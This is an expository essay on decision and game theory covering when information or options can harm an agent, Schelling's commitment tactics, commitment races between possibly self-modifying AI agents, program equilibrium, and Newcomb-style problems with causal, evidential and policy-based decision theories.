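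Bassan and colleagues add that better information can leave a player worse off even in a zero-sum game if the players have different beliefs. Suppose two people are about to bet £1 at even odds on a race that has already been run, and each is 60 per cent confident of winning. Each expects to gain 20p, although their winnings must add up to zero. If one of them learns the result and the other knows this, the other will refuse to bet, so each should be willing to pay up to 20p to prevent this.

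*Positive value of information in games* gives a condition under which information is good for everyone. With the better information, one combination of payoffs must be at least as good for every player as any other combination they could reach. The paper proves that the game then has an equilibrium with those payoffs, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for any player. A team whose members all have the same payoffs meets the condition, and so does an agent acting alone. The informed version of Osborne's game doesn't meet it, because Rose gets 0 when Colin gets his best possible payoff of 3.

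The condition is also necessary in a limited sense. Whenever a set of possible payoffs has no combination that is best for everyone, some game with those possible payoffs, though not necessarily every one, has a player who prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Even when the condition holds, an informed team may do badly, since it may have other equilibria and settle on a bad one.

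### News that arrives before insurance

Information can also harm players when they all receive it at once. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will yield 100 and the other nothing, with each field equally likely to be the good one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the crop he ends up with. On his own, a farmer has an expected utility of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5. If the farmers agree in advance to split the crop equally, each is sure to get 50, which has a utility of about 7.07.

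Now suppose a forecaster announces which field will fail before the farmers can make their agreement. The farmer with the good field no longer wants to share, and the other has nothing to offer him. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is only 5. A guaranteed crop of 25 would give him the same utility, so each would give up as much as half of the 50 he would get from sharing to prevent the announcement.

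Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described this effect for a whole market. In his model, risk-averse people hold different claims to a future harvest. If they learn about the harvest before they can trade, they face an added risk that the news will make their claims worthless. He concluded that these people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep silent until they had traded.

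The harm depends on timing. If the farmers have already signed a binding agreement, each will still get 50 after the announcement. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, in which case it does no harm of this kind. But a genetic test whose results everyone sees before anyone can buy health insurance would put people in the position of farmers who haven't yet signed.

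News can also help production. Suppose the announcement comes early enough for the farmer with the good field to plant more, and that he keeps the whole crop. The farmers would welcome the news only if his crop exceeded 200, because half the square root of 200 is about 7.07. Hirshleifer therefore says that people must weigh the gains from better production against the added risk.

Private knowledge is different, because the person who has it can trade with people who don't. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone has the same stock of corn now and will have either a large or a small harvest next year. Someone who alone knew which was coming could trade at the old prices, and the prospect of this raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If he speculated with everything he had and then published the news, it would rise to 10.88. But if everyone learned the news together, prices would adjust,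 nobody would end up with more corn, and expected utility would stay at 9.54. Each person therefore has reason to pay for a private forecast even though a public one is worth nothing to the community.

Private information may leak to an opponent. *Strategic Information Asceticism* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser, 2026) studies people who forgo information to keep it from their opponents, with market testing as its main application. Suppose a market test would add 1 to a company's expected profit by helping it plan its launch. With probability 1/2 the test will show high demand, and a rival who finds this out will enter the market and cost the company 6. If the chance of a leak is q, the test is worth 1 − 3q, so the company should skip it if q is more than 1/3. If the rival would enter only half the time after learning of high demand, the company should skip the test only if q is more than 2/3.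 The rival responds only if it learns the test result, whereas Rose responds without learning the state.

### Are games a special case?

According to Osborne's textbook, a player in a game can be worse off with more information if the other players know that she has it, whereas a person deciding alone can't be, because she can ignore it. Wheeler reports that this is the usual view of how games differ from individual decisions, and he rejects it.

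He agrees that Colin is worse off, and traces the loss to a failure of act-state independence, the assumption that the probabilities of the relevant states don't depend on what the agent does. For Colin, Rose's choice is part of the state of the world. Colin should be certain that she will play B if he openly stays ignorant and T if he openly looks, but Good's proof requires the same probabilities in both cases. Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree about this, because seeing Colin look causes Rose to switch.

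On this diagnosis, Good's theorem needs no special exception for games, because one of its premises is false in them. The same premise fails in Seidenfeld's toy case and in the case of the cook who opens the oven, neither of which has a second player. Wheeler credits Kadane, Seidenfeld and Schervish with tracing several other puzzles to the same failure. Hirshleifer's farmers fit the diagnosis less neatly. The announcement doesn't change which field will fail, but it removes sharing from each farmer's options, because sharing requires the other farmer's consent.

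The test for free information gives the same answer. If Colin openly looks and then plays L, as he would have done without looking, he gets 2ε instead of 2, because Rose responds to his having the information whether or not he uses it. The information is therefore not free, even though he paid nothing for it.

Wheeler also offers a counterexample to Osborne's claim about people deciding alone. The agent in it has a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single credence, and chooses the act with the best worst-case expected value. This agent doesn't maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense, so the example doesn't settle whether Osborne is right about agents that do. Ann's case is a better objection, since she does maximise expected utility but may still refuse to see a coin toss because she doubts her future reasoning.

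So the distinction between decisions and games doesn't separate harmless information from harmful information. The distinction is still a useful warning, because act-state independence is a reasonable assumption about the weather but often a poor one about people who are watching the agent.

Colin also can't decide whether to look just from knowing that independence fails. The cook can measure how much heat escapes, but Colin has to work out how Rose will respond from her payoffs and from what she expects him to do. Her response could also have favoured him. For example, a patient may follow advice more carefully if she knows that her doctor has read the test results, and the doctor then has an extra reason to read them.

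## Why can a player gain by giving up options?

Suppose a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim but fears she will inform on him. Going free and informing is worth 10 to her, going free and keeping quiet 9, and dying 0. Once free, she would inform, because 10 is more than 9. The kidnapper foresees this, so he kills her. If she could make herself unable to inform, he would release her and she would get 9.

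Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a kidnapper and his victim searching desperately for a way to commit her to silence. She can confess to something she could be blackmailed for, or, if she has done nothing of that kind, she can do it in front of him. He would then know that informing on him would do her more harm than good.

Binding herself leaves her utilities unchanged. It changes only the kidnapper's expectations, and therefore what he does. A lone agent can't gain this way because nobody responds to its commitments.

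Schelling's general claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games, without reading the book itself. He then spent five years with the Marshall Plan and in aid and military negotiations, where he saw people use the tactic of binding themselves all the time.

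His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to get it for $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, he gains nothing by claiming that he won't go higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept.

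The bet changes what happens if the buyer pays $17,000, but not how much he values money or the house. Schelling (1980) makes this precise in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, where he treats a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of one's own payoffs.

### A leader and a follower

In the following game, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

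| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. So the follower expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader visibly gives up the option of playing Up, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. He gains by giving up the option that was better for him whatever she did.

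A large enough penalty would work as well as removing the option. If the leader has to pay 1.5 for playing Up, Up is worth −0.5 against Left and 1.5 against Right, less than Down gives him in either case. The follower expects Down and plays Right, so he gets 2 and never pays the penalty. If the penalty is only 0.5, he still prefers Up, she still plays Left, and he gets 0.5 instead of 1. In the venture, where no other player responded, a penalty for investing could only lower the agent's expected utility.

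The leader can do better still by committing to toss a fair coin and play Up on heads and Down on tails. The follower then expects 1/2 from either Left or Right. If she breaks the tie in his favour and plays Right, he gets 3 or 2 with equal chance, an average of 2.5. If he doesn't trust her to do so, he can play Up 49 per cent of the time, which makes Right strictly better for her and gives him an average of 2.49. This works only if the follower knows that the coin binds him but can't see how it lands before she moves. If she could, she would play Left on heads and Right on tails, and he would average only 1.5.

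The ability to commit to a mixture matters because committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off. Suppose the leader wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the follower wants the opposite. If he commits to heads, she shows tails and he loses 1. If he commits to a fair toss, he averages 0, as in the ordinary equilibrium.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games a leader who can commit to mixtures has, taken as a set, equilibrium payoffs at least as high as he would have in the simultaneous game. The basic reason is simple. The leader can always commit to whatever mixture he would have used in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium choice is still a best reply to it. If she breaks ties in his favour, he can't do worse than in that equilibrium, and he may be able to find a better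 mixture.

Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an act to each player and both have reason to obey. The follower can infer from her recommendation how likely each of the leader's acts is, and the recommended act is a best reply to that mixture. The leader's payoff is an average over the recommendations she might receive, so at least one of them gives him at least that average. He can commit to the mixture she would infer from that recommendation.

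*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, apart from games with special ties, if the leader's best commitment is to a single act, then that act and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. In the example, committing to Down makes Right strictly better for the follower, so she would still play Right if the leader sometimes played Up. Up gives him a higher payoff against Right, so he can improve on Down by mixing in some Up. A single act can therefore be his best commitment only if it is already his best reply to hers.

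### Getting the other side to believe it

The house buyer gains nothing from his bet unless the seller knows about it before she settles on a price. If she doesn't, he has only put $5,000 at risk. Schelling points out that a commitment also requires more than words. A person can post a signed cheque, but can't show over the telephone that it is signed.

The seller may also be able to undo the bet by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and he will get nothing. He should accept, and the buyer is then free to pay more. To prevent this, Schelling suggests betting with so many people that the seller can't afford to negotiate with them all.

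Institutions often provide firmer commitments. A buyer can send an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. Union officials who want $2 from an employer offering $1.60 may persuade their members that the company can easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would fail to get it. The officials would then lose their jobs if they settled for less, so management has reason to believe they will hold out for $2. Schelling says only that this is a plausible purpose of persuading the members, since an observer can rarely tell whether the officials planned it.

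Reputation can hold a player to a commitment only if others can see whether the player keeps it. A government that has promised its public not to make concessions can't easily make them in open negotiations, but it can more easily do so in secret. Two governments that both fear deadlock may therefore agree to negotiate in secret.

### When the follower sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in what the follower sees destroys the advantage of moving first. Suppose the leader in the example chooses first, and the follower gets a report of his choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. If she is certain that he will play Down, she will dismiss a report of Up as an error and play Right anyway. But if she will play Right whatever the report, he does better by playing Up and getting 3. So there is no equilibrium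 in which he is certain to play Down. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is the original one, where each gets 1.

The house buyer has the same problem if the seller can't observe perfectly whether he made the bet. If she is already certain that he made it, he has no reason to do so.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. The example has one too. Suppose the leader plays Up 1 per cent of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be correct or an error, so the follower is indifferent between Left and Right when she gets one. If she plays Left after 51 per cent of these reports, and always plays Right after a report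 of Down, the leader expects about 1.99 from either act. His occasional use of Up gives her a reason to take the reports seriously.

In this equilibrium the leader keeps nearly all of the advantage, but the follower must randomise at exactly the right rate when she has no reason to prefer that rate to any other. The absent-minded driver had the same difficulty. The game has a third equilibrium in which the leader expects only about 1.01, so theory alone doesn't determine what players will do.

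Later results on Bagwell's prediction are mixed. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives when the noise is small. Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game under many models of how players learn or evolve, and almost all of them allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes a laboratory experiment that used four versions of a similar game with reports of different quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. A little noise is therefore not a good reason to expect commitment to fail in practice.

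A similar difficulty arises when the follower must pay for an accurate look. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small charge leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't look at all. The two firms in the previous section show how this happens. The first firm earned 18 by producing 6 when the second could see its output, and 16 when neither could see the other's. Now suppose looking costs the second firm a penny. Whatever the chance that the second firm looks, the first has a single best output, so it doesn't randomise. The second can work out that output without looking, so it has no reason to pay the penny. Since the first firm's output no longer influences the second's, both produce 4 and earn 16.

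The leader and follower can avoid this result because the leader is willing to randomise. If looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays Up 1 per cent of the time, the follower looks half the time, and the leader still gets 2.

### Threats, and not being there to hear them

A player who makes a threat commits himself to doing something if the other player misbehaves, even though he would then prefer not to do it. In one of Schelling's examples, a man wants his companion to close a window and threatens to kill them both with a bomb if it stays open. The companion has no reason to believe him unless the man has made it impossible for himself to back down. If he has, and the companion knows it, the companion closes the window and the man never has to carry out the threat.

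Schelling argues that a threat can be plausible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the other person, which some game theorists had denied. Someone who wants your last slice of toast might threaten to blow his brains out all over your new suit. Whether you hand over the toast depends on whether you think he has arranged to have to do it, not on which of you would suffer more. Relative harm does matter if threats sometimes fail by mistake, because the threatener then has to allow for the chance of carrying his out.

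A possible victim can defend herself by being impossible to reach. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact anyone who would pay it. Schelling suggests that a law confining the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped might make the crime unprofitable, though he admits the idea is perhaps impractical. The relatives would lose the option of paying, and possible victims would be safer.

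The defence works only if the relatives make themselves unreachable, and the kidnapper knows they have, before he acts. Colin, in Osborne's game, likewise had to show Rose that he hadn't looked. If the kidnapper has already taken someone and committed himself to killing her unless he is paid, her relatives' absence makes matters worse.

A player can also gain by losing the ability to prove what they have done. A secret ballot stops voters from selling their votes and protects them from intimidation, because nobody can check whether a voter has obeyed a threat. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to reveal their votes, an intimidator could order them to do so.

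For the same reason, a player may be better off without the power to commit himself. If he can sign a binding contract, someone may threaten him until he signs one, but they would gain nothing by extorting a promise he can't make binding.

### The race to commit

So far only one player has been able to commit. Suppose now that both the buyer and the seller of the house can, and that she would sell for anything above $15,000. If neither commits, they split the difference at $17,500 and each gains $2,500. The buyer can commit himself to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller can commit herself to accept no less than $19,000. Their gains, in thousands of dollars with the buyer's first, are:

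| | Seller waits | Seller commits |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer waits | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| Buyer commits | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each can immediately see what the other has done, the first to commit wins and the second gives in. The sale still goes through, and they still share a gain of $5,000.

Schelling then supposes that they bargain by letter, and that each commitment takes effect when its author signs it. The letters may cross, leaving the buyer bound to $16,000 and the seller bound to $19,000, with no sale. In one equilibrium, each commits with probability 0.6, so there is a 36 per cent chance that both commit and the sale falls through. Each expects to gain $1,600. If neither could make binding commitments, each would gain $2,500, so each would pay up to $900 to remove that ability from both of them.

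The exact figures don't matter. In this equilibrium, each player expects the same amount from committing as from waiting. Waiting brings at most $2,500, and less whenever the other player commits, so each expects less than $2,500. In other equilibria, one player always commits and the other always waits. These waste nothing, but the players need some way to agree on who commits.

The buyer's position also depends on whether he reads his post. If he opens a letter and learns that the seller has committed herself to $19,000, he does best to pay it and gain $1,000. If she knows that he won't open any letters until he has sent his own, she can't deter him, so she does better to wait, and he gains $4,000. Being known not to look is therefore worth $3,000 to him. But the seller can also refuse to open her post, and if both refuse, they are back to the case where their letters cross.

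Committing early can also leave a player worse off if he could have learned something by waiting. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the seller's lowest price is really $17,000. If he commits to $16,000 now, the sale falls through in that case, and his expected gain is 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. If he first finds out her lowest price and then offers $1,000 above it, his expected gain is 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $3,600, so the information is worth $400. But if the seller commits to $19,000 while he is finding out, he gains only $1,000. He should commit without the information if the chance of this is above about 15 per cent. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies a general version of this choice, in which a player can move early and force the other to respond, or move late and choose the best response.

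Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that races to commit first could end in disaster. He considers agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and so don't care whether somebody created their present options through earlier bad behaviour. Such an agent gives in to anyone who has already made an irreversible threat, so others have reason to threaten it first. It has the same reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. Kokotajlo is worried about artificial intelligence that can modify itself. Schelling had noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, but self-modifying software might.

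An agent that can predict others accurately can weaken its position just by thinking about its opponent, without opening a letter. If it works out that the opponent will commit to $19,000 whatever happens, it has reason to concede at once. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent should not simulate its opponent until it has committed itself. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster, but no longer claimed that it made the other side's influence easy to resist.

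This worry seems strongest for agents that have no good way to make their commitments conditional. The house buyer could write "I will pay no more than $16,000, unless you have already committed yourself to a higher price that I would accept." This clause would prevent a stalemate, but a seller who knew about it would commit herself to $19,000. An agent therefore has to choose between avoiding a stalemate and holding out for a better price.

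### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make conditional commitments much more exact. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player in a game submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both normally defect. But suppose each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets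 at most 1. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not have helped, because the other player would have defected.

Two players who want to cooperate may still fail if their programs differ by a single space. A more forgiving program cooperates with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates outright, and every program in the chain then cooperates. Against a program that always defects, the forgiving program defects 99 per cent of the time, so the defector's average payoff is only 1.02. Another kind of program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two of these programs also cooperate with each other, if they can search through long enough proofs.

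Program equilibrium meets most of Schelling's conditions. The other side can see the commitment by reading the code, and nobody can undo it once the programs are running. Neither player has to go first. But Tennenholtz also proved that the payoffs in program equilibria include every feasible combination that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes the bad result in which both programs always defect. In the house sale, it includes every price from $15,000 to $20,000. If the buyer submits a program that insists on $16,000 and the seller submits one that insists on $19,000, the sale fails, just as it did by letter.

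So reading each other's code doesn't remove the conflict over who gets the better terms. Both players can gain from the power to commit when they want to rule out the same temptation, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can harm both when each wants the other to give in, particularly if neither can tell in time what the other has done. One possible remedy is a compulsory delay during which either player can still withdraw a commitment after seeing the other's. The buyer and seller would then discover that their letters had crossed in time to withdraw, although each would want the other to do it.

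## What happens when someone has predicted the agent's choice?

Colin could lose by openly learning the state because Rose reacted to what he knew. Now suppose that another person has already predicted what the agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. Nobody will react to the agent, and its choice comes too late to change the payoffs.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both boxes. The day before, a highly reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and it values money in proportion to the amount.

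A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If the agent's credence that the closed box is full is p, that box is worth p × $1,000,000 and the two together are worth $1,000 more. *Can you control the past?* points out that this holds for any p, so the agent doesn't need to know what the predictor did.

An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, the closed box alone is worth r × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000:

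| Accuracy of the predictor | Closed box only | Both boxes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| Almost 100% | about $1,000,000 | about $1,000 | about $999,000 |

Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, which is only slightly better than chance.

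The causal argument resembles an example of bad reasoning in Schwarz's lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she will have had more fun if she doesn't study. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Comparing acts state by state works only if the states are independent of the acts, but the two schools define independence differently. Evidential theorists mean that the act doesn't change the probability of the states, while causal theorists mean that it doesn't influence them. The contents of the closed box are independent of the agent's choice only in the causal sense. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus about which theory is right.

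### A price for being bound, and a price for not looking

Suppose a causal agent hears about the problem before the predictor has examined it, and can bind itself to take only the closed box. Binding itself now affects what she will find, and so what she will put in the box. If it binds itself, it expects r × $1,000,000. If it doesn't, it will take both boxes when the time comes, and it expects (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Binding is therefore worth the difference:

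(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

The last column of the table covers this case. With a nearly perfect predictor, the agent should pay up to about $999,000 to be bound. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit itself at this point should do so.

Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the same commitment costs the agent $1,000, whatever the box contains. An agent that is still free would pay nothing for it, and one already bound would pay up to $1,000 to be released. The agent's utilities haven't changed, and it has correctly foreseen everything it will do. The plan that was best before the prediction is no longer best afterward, because its only value was its effect on the prediction.

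An agent may never get the chance to benefit from binding itself, because the prediction may come too early. Meacham imagines a predictor who made her prediction before the agent was born. A causal agent can then never influence the prediction, so it takes both boxes even if it has always been able to bind itself.

An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem anyway, so it doesn't need to bind itself, but it will pay to avoid learning what is in the closed box. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a variant, Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the closed box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. As in the original problem, the predictor has predicted only whether the agent will take one box or two.

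Once the agent has looked, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more than taking one, whether it saw an empty box or $1,000,000. It will therefore take both, because its choice is no longer evidence about contents it has already seen. It knows this beforehand, and the predictor has probably predicted it. If the predictor's accuracy is r, looking is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If the agent doesn't look, it takes one box, which is worth r × $1,000,000. The difference is the same as before, so the agent should pay up to $799,000 not to look if the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, and about $999,000 if she is nearly perfect.

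The information is free, since an agent that looked and then took only the closed box would do just as well as one that took it without looking. But *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence among the conditions of Good's theorem, and that condition fails here, as it did for Colin. The evidential agent thinks the closed box is probably full if it doesn't look and probably empty if it does. Skyrms used a similar case to show that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory. A causal agent has no reason to refuse to look, because it will take both boxes anyway.

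### Causal agents can refuse information too

Skyrms argued that Good's theorem does hold for causal decision theory. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes two cases that suggest otherwise.

In "Rain", the agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. She left the other box empty. The agent begins with a credence of 1/2 that she expected it to look.

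If the causal agent doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth 1/2 × $2 = $1 by its present credences. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this, and will take the black box, which is worth only 1/2 × $1 = $0.50 by those same credences. The agent should therefore pay up to 50 cents not to look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes and looking can't change what is in them.

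The post traces the failure to the assumption that the agent's choice has no influence on what it might learn. That diagnosis works only if "I looked" counts as part of what the agent learns, because looking doesn't affect the rain. Looking is a symptom of a state that it doesn't cause. The agent ignores this symptom when deciding whether to look, as causal decision theory requires, but after looking it conditionalises on everything it knows, including the fact that it looked. Its later credences will therefore not average out to its present ones, although Good's proof requires that they do.

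The agent's judgement about whether to look also depends on what it expects to do. If it is initially 80 per cent confident that the predictor expected it to look, the black box is worth 80 cents and the white box 40 cents, so it should look. Looking and not looking are equally good at a credence of 2/3. An agent that leans towards looking, and takes this as evidence that the predictor expected it to look, may persuade itself to do so.

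In "Middle Knowledge", a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and she has put $1 in that box. Somebody who saw her do it hands the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is true. If the agent doesn't read the note, it will take the box she predicted and get $1. If it reads the note, it will take the box named there, with an expected payoff of $0.90. It should therefore pay up to $0.10 not to read the note.

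This time Good's proof fails at its first line, which equates the value of choosing now with the expected utility of the best act. A causal agent doesn't know which box it is disposed to take, so it values each at 50 cents. But it values the chance to choose at $1, because it expects the money to be in whichever box it picks. The note therefore looks like a gain of 40 cents when compared with the 50 cents, but it is really a loss of 10 cents from the $1. An evidential agent doesn't face this mismatch, because it values each box at $1, given that it takes that box.

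*Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* finds that causal decision theory can recommend against free observations, but never to an agent that can control its future choices. In Rain, an agent that can bind itself to take the white box loses nothing by looking. In Middle Knowledge, an agent that has to settle its whole plan at the start values ignoring the note and taking black at 50 cents, and reading the note and following it at 90 cents, so it reads the note. Good's theorem still holds, but the agent could have expected $1 by leaving the note unread and simply picking a box.

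A causal agent may even gain by binding itself long after the prediction. In a case that Meacham takes from Reed Richter, Death chose weeks ago whether to wait for a man in Damascus or Aleppo, by reliably predicting where he would go. The man is now halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will give him a much worse death if he is still outside. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. He wanders like this for four hours, thirsty and tired, before he has to make for the nearer city. If he could bind himself to either city at the start, he could spend those four hours in a tavern.

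The man's trouble comes from observing his own inclinations, which give him free information. Skyrms gives a version without the walk, in which a demon puts money in whichever of two boxes she predicts the agent won't choose. Each time the agent leans towards one box, the other looks better. If the agent keeps updating, it may never choose and so get nothing. Skyrms concludes that causal decision theory can then recommend deciding at once, because deliberation as a whole isn't free.

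### A rescue and a coin toss

The next two cases are problems for both theories. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives a version of Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone with no money is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will take her to the city only if he predicts she will pay him $1,000 once she gets there. He can't make her pay after they arrive.

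Once the hitchhiker has arrived, paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. A causal agent therefore keeps the money. So does an evidential agent, because she already knows that she has been rescued and paying would give her no further evidence of it. The driver foresees this and leaves either agent in the desert. If survival is worth as much to the hitchhiker as $1,000,000, binding herself to pay is worth $999,000. The kidnapper's victim in Schelling's example also needed a way to bind herself, but she had to show the kidnapper convincing proof, whereas the driver can predict what the hitchhiker will do.

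In counterfactual mugging, the agent never receives anything in return for its payment. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that can still influence the prediction should therefore pay up to $4,950 to be bound. But if it isn't bound and has seen the coin land tails, it can no longer get the $10,000, and paying would only lose it $100. Both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay, so an accurate predictor would have given them nothing on heads.

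An evidential agent also has reason to avoid seeing the coin. Suppose it may say in advance whether it will pay on tails, and the predictor has already predicted that answer. If the agent hasn't seen the toss, saying yes is good evidence that the predictor will pay on heads, so the answer is worth $4,950 to it. If it has seen tails, it says no, so it should pay up to $4,950 to answer before seeing the toss. A causal agent that arrives after the prediction would say no in either case, since a promise to pay can only cost it money.

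The earlier argument against binding fails in these cases because it assumed that what the agent does after one result has no effect on its payoff after another. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is the worse act, but a plan to pay on tails is the better plan because it raises the payoff on heads.

### Choosing a whole policy

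Some theorists conclude that an agent should choose the plan, or policy, that has the highest value at the outset and then follow it, even if nothing binds the agent to it. Such an agent pays the driver and the mugger. Updateless decision theory is the best-known proposal of this kind, and according to the forum post it amounts to doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, gives similar results. Its agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, in which case a predictor who had correctly modelled the procedure would have made a different prediction. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is another proposal in this family.

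Choosing a policy is meant to give an agent the benefits of binding itself without a physical restraint or a contract. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays him $100. Making the threat takes some effort, so he makes it only if he predicts that the agent will pay. An agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the threat, and it doesn't have to foresee this blackmailer and commit in advance to refusing him.

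A policy-chooser also has less reason to avoid information. In Viewcomb, it can choose the policy "look, and take only the closed box whatever I see". The prediction depends only on which boxes the agent takes, so this policy is worth as much as taking one box without looking. Similarly, in Middle Knowledge, the policy "take black, whatever the note says" is worth $1. As in Savage's comparison of plans, the agent can always choose a plan that ignores what it learns.

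That argument fails if the predictor responds to looking itself, for example by leaving the closed box empty whenever she predicts that the agent will look. No policy that includes looking is then worth more than about $1,000, while taking the closed box unseen is worth about $1,000,000. A policy-chooser should therefore pay up to about $999,000 not to look. Rain has the same structure. With a nearly perfect predictor, "don't look, and take white" is worth $2 and "look, and take black" is worth $1.

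Whether information counts as free in these cases depends on what the agent supposes would have been different if it had acted differently. A policy-chooser that looks and then acts as it would have done without looking gets an empty box, so it counts looking as very expensive. A causal agent facing the same closed box holds that the contents are already fixed and that looking costs nothing.

### When the policy turns out badly

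Critics object that agents who choose by policy perform acts that are plainly worse given what they know when they act. Meacham discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes whatever they see, and usually get $1,000. Someone who always takes only the box that may hold $1,000,000 usually gets $1,000,000. But if the predictor makes a mistake and leaves that box empty, the same policy requires the agent to take the empty box and give up the $1,000 in the other.

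The more flexible policy of taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty earns only $1,000 if the predictor is stingy, as Meacham supposes. Either prediction would be correct, since the agent would do whatever matched the contents it found, so a stingy predictor leaves the box empty.

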